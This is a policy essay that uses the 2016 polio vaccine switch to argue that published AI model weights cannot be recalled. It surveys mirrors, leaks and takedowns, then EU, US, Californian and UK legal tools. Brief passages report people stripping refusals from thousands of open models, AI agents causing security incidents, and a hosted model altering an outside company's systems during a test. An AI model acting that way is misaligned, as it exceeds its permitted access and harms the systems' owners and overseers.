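In rare cases, the live virus in oral polio vaccine paralyzes a vaccinated child or a close contact. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) estimates that the old three-type vaccine caused about 200 to 400 such cases a year worldwide. The virus can also circulate for months in a community where few children are immune, until it spreads and paralyzes much as wild polio does. By then it is multiplying beyond its maker's control, as a copied file can. But a chain of infection ends when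 it runs out of susceptible people, while a file can sit unchanged on a disk for years.

The vaccine covered all three types of poliovirus, but by 2015 continued use of the type 2 component appeared to be doing more harm than good. Nobody had found a case of wild type 2 polio since 1999, yet the type 2 vaccine virus accounted for more than 97 percent of the 686 paralysis cases caused by circulating vaccine viruses since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015).

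### The withdrawal of April 2016

Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type oral polio vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. The switch was the largest recall of a medicinal product up to that time. Immunization programs had been using about 2 billion doses of the old vaccine a year, according to *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*. Manufacturers stopped making it, and governments were supposed to destroy what was left. Countries also had to offer at least one dose of an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot spread.

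The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the international partnership that coordinated the switch, initially called it a success. In the first two years, paralysis from circulating type 2 vaccine viruses occurred in only four countries. Cases rose to 84 in seven countries in the third year, 544 in 21 countries in the fourth, and more than 1,000 in the fifth. Two outside experts, Molodecky and Sutter, evaluated the switch at GPEI's request and concluded that it had failed. Over eight years, outbreaks paralyzed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016.

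Annual outbreak cases rose roughly eightfold, from about 50 to about 410. Molodecky and Sutter describe a tenfold rise, but they compare totals from periods of different lengths. Their comparison also leaves out the paralysis the switch prevented in vaccinated children and their contacts. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 percent of such cases to type 2. If the total was 200 to 400 a year, the switch may have prevented as many as 600 to 1,200 cases over eight years. This benefit is substantial but much smaller than the roughly 2,900 extra outbreak cases, a figure that assumes outbreaks would otherwise have continued at their old rate.

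Leftover vaccine may have caused some of the outbreaks, but the evaluation's draft annex and final report differ on how many. Most countries checked fewer than 30 percent of their local health facilities, and inspectors found substantial amounts of the old vaccine in the places they did check. The draft annex, published by GPEI (2024), called the leftover stock "key to overall failure" and said it had probably started several outbreaks. The more cautious final report tied nearly all new outbreaks to places where health workers had recently used type 2 vaccine on purpose, and named only Pakistan's 2019 outbreak as a possible result of leftover vials. That outbreak spread across Pakistan and Afghanistan and paralyzed more than 500 children.

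Health workers still gave children live type 2 vaccine drops to fight the outbreaks, because the injected vaccine protects a child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from spreading through the gut. Where a campaign missed too many children, the virus in the drops could start another outbreak. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26 separate outbreaks after the switch, and 22 of them began with vaccine used inside the country.

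The withdrawal also made each remaining virus more dangerous, because children born after April 2016 had no gut immunity to type 2. Planners had expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer after that, so they set aside 519 million doses of type 2 vaccine. When outbreaks multiplied instead, nobody could quickly make more vaccine, because manufacturers had shut down bulk production to keep the virus contained. Officials rationed the doses, and by the fourth year nearly half of the viruses detected were in areas that the vaccination campaigns had not covered.

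Molodecky and Sutter blame the response to the outbreaks more than the decision to withdraw the vaccine. Pakistan and Syria quickly ended their first outbreaks with large, repeated vaccination campaigns. In Egypt, where more than 95 percent of children receive their routine vaccines, a type 2 virus circulated for about two years without paralyzing anyone. For the eventual withdrawal of types 1 and 3, Molodecky and Sutter suggest going region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. They also want manufacturers to keep producing the vaccine so that officials could reverse the withdrawal.

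The outbreaks have not ended. Type 2 vaccine viruses caused 395 cases of paralysis in 2023 and 449 in 2024, according to *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication*. In late 2024, laboratories in five European countries found a strain in sewage and traced it to an outbreak in Nigeria.

### A more stable vaccine

Researchers had been working on a safer type 2 vaccine since 2011. The resulting vaccine, nOPV2, is still a live virus, but they altered its genome to make dangerous changes less likely. They stabilized the stretch of RNA that does most to keep the vaccine virus weak. Polioviruses can also swap RNA with related viruses in the gut, which could replace that whole stretch at once, so the researchers took an element that the virus needs to copy itself and moved it to the same region. A virus that lost the region in a swap would probably lose this element too. They also modified the enzyme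 that copies the RNA so that it makes fewer errors.

Before testing the new polio vaccine in people, its developers grew candidate strains under conditions that normally make the old strain revert to a virulent form, then sequenced the resulting viruses. They also injected the strains into the spinal cords of mice bred to be susceptible to polio, as described in *Enabling accelerated vaccine roll-out for Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*.

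Researchers also studied the virus shed by vaccinated people in trials. *Genetic and phenotypic stability of poliovirus shed from infants* covers two trials in Panama in which infants received either the old type 2 vaccine or nOPV2. The researchers sequenced the virus in 86 stool samples and tested 72 of them in mice. The old strain reverted quickly. In *Assessment of genetic changes and neurovirulence*, a similar study of earlier trials, virus shed after nOPV2 had not reverted at the main site responsible for weakening it and was little or no more dangerous to mice.

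The World Health Organization authorized nOPV2, a novel oral polio vaccine, for emergency use in November 2020, and health workers have since given more than a billion doses. The vaccine has started about a quarter as many new outbreaks as the old one would have, according to *Monitoring the Risk of Type-2 Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Emergence*. But Molodecky and Sutter had already counted at least 15 outbreaks that began with nOPV2 and caused 94 cases of paralysis. In Uganda, researchers found a strain that had swapped RNA twice and become dangerous to the nervous system, according to *Higher stability of novel live-attenuated oral poliovirus type 2 (nOPV2)*.

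Outbreaks caused by nOPV2 seem to start only about once in tens of millions of doses, which is too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. The developers could still test for the change that makes an outbreak possible, and from those tests they correctly predicted that nOPV2 would be safer than the old vaccine. The tests did not show that it would be completely safe.

### Did irreversibility raise the standard for approval?

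The FDA has mainly added follow-up for gene therapies. It asks for some extra evidence in advance, such as animal studies of how long a product persists, but companies can sell a product before the 15 years of observation are over, and the FDA acknowledges in its guidance that the period will often still be running at approval. Skysona reached the market after trials in 67 boys, far fewer people than are usually needed in trials of a tablet that patients can stop taking.

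The main reason to accept a treatment that can't be undone is that the disease is so severe. A boy with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy can't wait 15 years for the results of a safety study, because the disease will destroy his brain long before then. If he has no matched donor, a 15 percent risk of blood cancer from the treatment may be worth taking.

That argument is weaker for a live vaccine. A gene therapy patient takes the risk and may also benefit, but a vaccine virus can paralyze a child in another country whose parents had no say in its use. Researchers did test specifically whether nOPV2 could revert, which is stronger evidence about an irreversible danger than follow-up alone. Even so, WHO allowed its use in a year when outbreaks from the old vaccine strain paralyzed more than 1,000 children, three years before granting it full prequalification.

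Waiting for better evidence can also do irreversible harm. Molodecky and Sutter found that many countries delayed their response to outbreaks because they were waiting for nOPV2 and had heard that the older vaccine was risky. Meanwhile, the virus kept spreading and paralyzed more children.

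## Why copied weights cannot be collected

When governments withdrew the old polio vaccine, they checked too few clinics and left vials behind, but they could have checked more. A developer that wants its published weights back has no list of places to check, and any copy it misses can be copied without limit.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks prepared with help from more than 100 experts, concludes that nobody can take back every copy of a model once the public can download its weights. Hosting sites can delete the file, and the report considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A motivated person can still get the model from a copy posted elsewhere or saved on a disk.

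### Where the file goes after publication

Developers often publish weights on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post and download models. The site shows how often people download each model, and if the developer requires registration, it also has the names of those who registered. The developer can delete the page at any time, but this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

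Some of these people never meant to keep a copy. Many programs that run models save the weights to the user's disk the first time and load them from there afterwards. When the original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, disappeared in August 2024, the Hugging Face user dn6 told others that their programs should still work if the files were already on their disks. People without a saved copy could point their programs to a different address.

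A mirror is another address for the same file, created when somebody uploads it again under another account or on another site. Mirrors are public, so the developer can look for them. Exact copies are easy to recognize by their hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. For example, the main file on Comfy-Org's archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, has the same hash as the one that had disappeared. The developer can ask the host to delete a mirror, but its legal case depends partly on the license. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two common licenses, let anyone redistribute the file, so a developer that chose either has probably given up its best argument for removal.

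When weights are shared peer-to-peer, the developer has no host to complain to. With BitTorrent, the most common system, people download pieces of a file from one another and pass on the pieces they already have. The developer can join in and see the internet addresses of those sharing at that moment, but not of those who finished earlier and left. A website that lists the download may agree to remove the link, but the file stays on every participant's computer.

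People also make compressed versions for smaller machines. Comfy-Org, for example, posted a reduced-precision version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 next to the exact copy. Changing even one number changes a file's hash, so a search for exact copies will miss these versions.

Fine-tuned versions of a model are even harder to trace than exact copies. Each is a new file with its own name, but it keeps most of what the original model learned. Uploaders on Hugging Face can label a fine-tuned model with the name of the original, and many do, but anyone who wants to hide the connection can leave the label blank. Deleting the original does not affect the fine-tuned versions, which can themselves be fine-tuned again.

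A developer cannot see copies in private storage, such as those on a laptop, a company server or a backup drive. In *sd1.5backup*, the Hugging Face user hyliu posted a 15.2-gigabyte archive of the deleted Stable Diffusion files. The developer had no way of knowing about that copy until it was posted.

These steps do not happen in a fixed order. Private storage begins with the first completed download, so the developer loses control of the copies then, even if it keeps finding and deleting public ones for years. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also places the loss of control at the first completed download.

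The developer also loses most of the evidence that would justify a recall. Doctors who suspected a drug reported their patients' reactions, and a company that hosts a model can examine what users ask it. When someone runs a model at home, the developer receives no such information and will hear of harm only if a victim, a journalist or the police trace it back to the model.

### The arithmetic of one surviving copy

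Suppose 1,000 people hold a weights file and the developer asks them all to delete it. Each complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004 percent

On average ten copies survive. The result depends heavily on how many people hold the file.

| Number of holders | Chance that no copy survives if each deletes with probability 0.99 | The same with probability 0.999 |
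|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

The first row shows why a developer that gives its weights to ten companies under contract can reasonably hope to get every copy deleted. By the third row, the attempt almost certainly fails, even with better compliance than any drug recall achieves.

One remaining copy is enough to restore the supply if its owner is willing to share it. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, uploading a 140-gigabyte model takes about three hours. After that, anyone can download it again, including the 990 people who deleted their copies.

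Recovering 99 percent of a drug's remaining stock removes about 99 percent of the remaining exposure if production has stopped, patients would otherwise have taken all of the stock, and harm is proportional to the number of doses. All three conditions are roughly true of a painkiller. The first fails for weights because every holder can make more copies. Deleting 99 percent of the copies would still reduce exposure by about 99 percent if the remaining holders kept theirs to themselves.

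The calculation for weights assumes that holders act independently and are equally likely to cooperate. But people who obey the same law or read the same warning tend to act alike, which makes complete deletion more likely. If all 1,000 holders made a single joint decision, the chance would be 99 percent. Holders also differ in how cooperative they are, which makes complete deletion less likely. If 999 people are certain to delete the file and one is certain to refuse, average compliance is 99.9 percent and the chance of complete deletion is zero. For a popular model, these differences probably matter more than the tendency to act alike, since some people archive models because they expect them to disappear.

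How much a surviving copy matters depends on the type of harm. Some harms grow with the number of users, and for these a partial takedown works much like a partial drug recall. Suppose people use a voice-cloning model for fraudulent phone calls, and removing the main download page deters 90 percent of its users. Fraud might then fall by nearly 90 percent, though probably by less, because the users who look for a mirror are the ones who want the model most.

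Other harms need only one person with the skill, the intent and a working copy. Suppose five people would use a model to attempt an attack that could kill thousands, and a takedown gives each of them an independent 50 percent chance of never finding it. The chance that at least one of them gets it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If only one such person exists, the same takedown cuts the chance to 50 percent. Removal is therefore still worth trying, but a 50 percent chance that such a person gets the model is hardly acceptable, and determined attackers are the least likely to give up when a link stops working.

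### Attempts to withdraw a model

Several developers have tried to take back weights that had already spread, beginning with Meta in 2023. On February 24, Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set of weights on the anonymous message board 4chan a week later. Other people soon put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face.

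Meta objected that the copies breached its terms. A takedown notice quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described one copy as an unauthorized distribution and a copyright infringement, and that copy went offline. But CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to download through various torrents, and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page. Meta knew which researchers it had approved, presumably including whoever leaked the model, but this didn't help it find the people who downloaded the leaked copies.

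In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it within hours because they had skipped a compulsory check for toxic output. In an apology dated April 16, which Android Authority reproduced, the WizardLM team promised to publish the model again once it had finished the test. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had by then downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

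OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for customers, had also begun to offer WizardLM-2. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, which still invited readers to try it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". The larger WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache license, so people could copy it without asking Microsoft. Drug companies and regulators have often taken years to withdraw a drug after the first published report of harm. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within a few hours, but people had already copied it.

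Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for nearly two years when Runway, which had posted it, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. Runway attributed the removal to a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. But researchers had been pressing for the removal of such models since December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, a dataset used to train them. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford had identified this older, lightly filtered version as the most popular model for making explicit images. It also reports that, days before the removal, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available.

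Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, had earlier asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page for the model, then dropped the request. After Runway removed the model itself, a community account called SD v1.5 had a replacement up by September 7, 2024. In April 2025 the replacement's download counter, which covers roughly the previous month, stood at 3.77 million. Far fewer people were involved, since automated systems download the same file repeatedly, but the count shows that the supply had recovered.

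On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. In a notice dated September 5 on the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft said it had removed the code because people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its purpose. Microsoft also took down the largest version of the weights, but its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed a smaller one in 2026.

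A community copy, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), says its maintainers made their backup on September 4, after Microsoft removed the originals. Two days later they promised unofficial code for training the model further. Another copy, *vibevoice-models*, dates the removal to September 5 and traces the largest weights to a copy made the day before. On either account, a public replacement was available within about a day of the removal.

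The clearest attempt to remove many models at once also came in 2025. In May, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, decided to ban models that reproduce real people's likenesses, because payment companies objected to their use for nonconsensual pornography. It gave uploaders a short notice period, during which users organized an archive, and then deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model", and a separate website that helped people find them.

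If those were all the copies, Civitai's ban removed about 90 percent of these models from public view and made the rest harder to find. That would meaningfully reduce a harm that depends heavily on easy access. The 90 percent figure is probably too high, because users were still uploading models at the time and the count covered only one site. A drug recall depends on giving notice, but Civitai's notice period made its ban less effective by giving people time to save the files before they were removed.

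Copying has not slowed since. Microsoft (2026) released Mage-Flow, a family of image models, on July 22, 2026. Within four days, Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page offered repackaged files, including a compressed version. The original page for one of the models has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A user who had already archived the files re-posted an unmodified copy, also titled *Mage-Flow*, so researchers could still get them.

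These cases probably overstate how reliably a given model survives. They involve popular models, and if a developer deletes an obscure one after a dozen downloads, it may vanish without anyone noticing. None of these developers announced that its model could help someone kill large numbers of people, either. After such a warning, hosts might act faster and many holders might delete their copies. But others might save the file because of the warning, and by the arithmetic above, one of them is enough for the model to survive.

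### Why corrections fail too

Manufacturers often repair a faulty product instead of recovering it, and the FDA's definition of a recall includes such corrections. A company that hosts a model can correct it for everyone at once. DeepInfra, which runs models for other businesses, did something similar when it stopped offering Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, customers could keep using the old address, and the company redirected their requests to a newer model without their having to do anything.

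The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, can't guarantee that users will adopt it. A weights file doesn't check for new versions. A business that has tested its product with the old model may not want the results to change, and a person who values the model for a flaw, such as a weak filter, has even less reason to replace it.

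Releasing a corrected version also doesn't fix models already fine-tuned from the flawed one. The company that made each model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version, which it can do only if it still exists, still has its training data and knows about the flaw. Bengio and colleagues note that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses. The original developer may not know who those companies are, so it may be unable to warn them directly.

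Repairing the training data also does not change models already trained on it. LAION withdrew its dataset as soon as Stanford reported the abusive images, and eight months later it published a clean version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed. The clean version helps anyone who trains a new model. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw existing models that could still produce such images.

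Even when a holder installs an update, it may not last. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are part of the weights, which anyone who has a copy can alter. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report published by WXXI News, reports that this has become much easier. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models from which people had removed the refusals with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

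That tenfold growth matters for a recall because it shows that many people now make and share the change an update would be meant to prevent. It does not mean ten times as much harm. Many of the 6,000 are probably versions of the same few originals, and the count doesn't measure how many people use them or for what. Some uses are legitimate. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and police can use them to simulate terrorist plots. But the count also leaves out every altered model that its owner never published.

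Developers can try other protections. The *vibevoice-models* page lists several that Microsoft gave VibeVoice, including a spoken notice that the audio is artificial, a hidden watermark and logs of users' requests. Its uploader writes that all of them are built into the weights and survive in the copy. That can't be true of the logs, because only the service running the model can record requests. Developers can test before release how well protections inside the weights survive deliberate changes.

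The copies can also put at risk models whose weights were never released. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, where monitoring would make the same search harder. The company hosting a closed model can then fix it, but the attackers still have their copy of the open-weight model.

### Surviving is not the same as being used

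Copied weights do no harm until someone runs them, and the largest models are expensive to run. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. It fits on a portable drive, but to run it at a useful speed, someone would need to hold most of its weights in fast memory. That would take more than 20 high-end gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, which few hobbyists have. Mage-Flow needs only about 18 to 20 gigabytes, according to Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* description, so it can run on one such card.

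The cost of hardware limits how many people can run a very large model, which helps most against harms that grow as more people use the model. It hinders a government or a well-funded criminal group much less, and anyone with enough money can rent suitable computers by the hour. The protection also weakens as hardware gets cheaper and people find better ways to compress models. A file that needs a rack of chips today may run on an office computer some years from now.

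Old models also lose users to better ones. DeepInfra gave low usage as its reason for replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Comfy-Org describes the model as several generations out of date. Between April and November 2025, the monthly count on the SD v1.5 mirror fell from 3.77 million to 2.36 million, and the count for a companion model for editing parts of an image fell from 3.31 million to 476,000.

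This decline resembles the way a withdrawn drug gradually leaves people's homes, but it is slower and has no definite end. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, was still getting over two million downloads a month more than a year after Runway removed it. Users who leave may also move to a newer open-weight model that is equally easy to misuse, so the harm can continue even as use of the old model declines. The people who stay longest may be those who want something newer models lack, such as the light filtering that made Stable Diffusion 1.5 popular for explicit images.

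For some dangers, a surviving copy becomes less harmful with age. A model that can find flaws in today's software is less useful to an attacker once defenders have used stronger models to find and fix the same flaws. Security researchers told NPR that companies with access to the best closed models may have this advantage over attackers who rely on open-weight ones. Instructions for making a poison don't go out of date in the same way, because the human body can't be fixed as software can.

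## What governments and hosting sites can do after release

A published model cannot be recalled, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also concludes. But someone has to post a copy before strangers can download it, and anyone who runs it has to own or rent a computer. Governments can act against these people and companies, and hosting sites can act without being ordered to.

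### The EU's power to request a recall

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Its strongest power is in Article 93, which lets it request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't comply.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps the Commission would normally take first. Its AI Office asks the provider for documents. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, who may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding and close the matter,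 much as it settles competition cases.

The Act doesn't strictly require all of these steps. The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 mentions an evaluation only as a condition for requesting measures that reduce a risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't mention one. In an emergency the Commission could probably request a recall without either step, although it would have to show that this was "necessary and appropriate".

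In July 2026, the European Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider may also have to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its binding commitments.

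The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so when the evidence at first sight points to an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This emergency power resembles the "imminent hazard" suspension in US drug law. For a weights file, it is most useful before publication, since even Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 within hours came too late.

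Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion. The €15 million figure is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which includes many small developers. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or access, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* applies the 3 percent ceiling to those failures too, which fits the wording of Article 101.

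The Commission does not appear to have used its recall power yet. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq). One set of questions dealt with safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had caused several security incidents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details. An open letter urged it to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

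If the Commission used Article 93 against a hosted model, the power would probably work well. The provider could block European users or switch the model off, and the Commission could check from a computer in Brussels whether it had done so. A few users might get around a regional block by disguising their location, but they would still depend on a service that the provider controls.

Suppose a French company has published a model under a permissive license and people have downloaded it a million times. The company can delete its download page, ask hosting sites to remove copies, and write to the business customers it knows. Fining it after that would achieve nothing more, because it can do nothing else. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to make a hosting site delete a mirror or a hospital stop running its copy.

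Other parts of EU law apply to some of these users. National authorities supervise most AI systems in their own countries, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so they could act against a company whose product runs on the model if the product itself breaks the rules. They would have to act on one product at a time, and this would not cover private individuals.

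### Export controls and the US federal review

An export control requires a company to get a license before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. It works when the government can identify who has the item and who is about to send it. Once a model's weights are published, anyone could have a copy and send it abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only "at the right chokepoints".

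Governments could act before publication, while the developer has the only copies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, including foreign models trained on certain chips subject to US export rules. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule did not cover published weights. A company would generally have needed a license to send its weights privately to a laboratory abroad, but the control no longer applied once it had published them. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the largest published model, so each larger open release could have exempted more closed models.

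The government said it would not enforce that rule, and repealed it in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement drops the control on weights and instead requires licenses for advanced chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of remote computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Chips are easier to control than weights because they can't be copied like a file. The license requirement may limit who can run the largest models on a large scale, but it won't affect someone who runs a small model on a gaming computer.

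According to an article in Just Security, export controls also do little about domestic misuse, and complying with them would require developers of open models to check each user's identity, which would end the open access that defines these models.

The developer's own country is the most useful place to control publication, and for many popular open-weight models that country is China. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads by mid-2026, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of these technologies even while the list is a draft, and that licensing a technology abroad counts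 as an export. It is less clear whether posting weights under a public license also counts. If it does, China could stop a future Qwen model before publication, but it could do nothing about copies already downloaded.

The US government's voluntary safety review of new models might have provided a similar check. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little is publicly known about the program, but that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he argues that giving a model away is no reason to exempt it from tests. Meta could switch off a hosted model if something went wrong, but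 it could not take back published weights, so the exemption covers the release that most needs a review.

### California's shutdown duty

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version defined this to include all copies of a model and everything derived from it. Open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text therefore limited the duty to stopping training and shutting down models and derivatives the developer controlled.

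The amendment was necessary because no developer can shut down every copy of a model after publishing its weights. Requiring this would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights, which the legislature had not chosen to enact. But the amendment also let a developer publish a model, lose all ability to stop it, and still comply with the shutdown rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

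A federal bill may have the same drafting problem. Two members of the House of Representatives have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency shutdown authority, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. Thezvi had not yet studied the bill in detail. If the authority covers only computers that the developer controls, it will not affect published copies. If it also covers those copies, the bill will have to specify who must shut them down.

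### Hosts, cloud companies and licenses

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model under their own terms of use, without a new law and faster than a government can complete a procedure. How well removal works depends on whether the site keeps checking for new uploads. Another account put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on Hugging Face within days of Runway taking it down. A site can block exact copies automatically, but employees would have to find altered versions by reading descriptions or running the files.

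Many users of open-weight models never download anything. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks can run these models on their own servers and sell access to them. For their customers the model is effectively hosted, so each company can end access for all its customers in one step. Ending access this way has the most effect on the largest models, because few people own a machine that can run them.

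A cloud company can't easily stop customers from renting an empty computer and loading their own copy of the model. It can forbid this in its terms, but to enforce the rule it would have to inspect private files or monitor what its customers run. Banks and hospitals that rent computers for confidential work would object. The company might compromise by checking only customers who rent enough hardware to run a very large model.

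Companies also disagree about what deserves removal. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, which the license allowed. A government order would settle such disagreements for every host in its territory. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should look to the firms that provide access to models and abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. These firms know their customers and can switch off one service without banning a technology, but they can't control copies running on other people's machines.

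A developer can also try to end the license, but the Apache license doesn't allow this because the permission it grants is irrevocable. Meta's Llama licenses require users who break the terms to stop using the model and delete it. That gives Meta a legal claim against a company that has a reputation to protect, but Meta first has to learn of the breach. People who got the file from a stranger never agreed to the license. Meta could still accuse them of infringing its copyright, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by an automatic process.

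The license for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserved a right to restrict misuse of the model remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But the file contained no means of restricting use remotely or moving users to a newer version.

### Making possession a crime

A government can also threaten people who keep copies with prosecution. The UK government took this approach in the Crime and Policing Bill, which it introduced in February 2025. The version that the House of Commons passed that June would make it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

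Police can enforce this kind of law without a list of who has the file. They can charge a person when they find it on a seized computer, perhaps while looking for something else. The seizure removes only the copies on that computer, so most of the law's effect has to come from people who delete the file, or never download it, because they fear prosecution. Sharing it also becomes riskier, since any new contact might be a police officer.

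The UK offense is workable because it covers only tools "made or adapted" to produce abuse images, such as an image model that an offender has fine-tuned on them, and almost nobody has an innocent reason to keep one. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 would presumably fall outside the offense because its makers built it to generate images of any kind, even though people have used it to produce abuse images.

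For a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability, the same approach would be much harder to defend. Suppose testers find that a popular model gives useful help with biological weapons a year after its publication. Hundreds of thousands of people might have it on their computers for writing code or translating letters. A law against possession would make them criminals unless it gave them time to delete the file. It would also need exceptions for researchers who study the danger, and police would have to decide which altered versions still counted. A government could write and enforce such a law, but few would want to prosecute people who had kept the model for harmless uses.

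The EU's ban on similar tools does not depend on possession. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell, put into service or use AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services. Most people find such apps through a store or a search engine, so pressure on these services may have more effect than prosecuting individual users.

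### Are weights protected speech?

In the US, a law against publishing or keeping weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before publishing.

The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that prevented him from posting the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. A panel of federal appeals judges found the code expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled and let him publish. According to an article in Lawfare, other courts have often cited the opinion even though it has no legal force.

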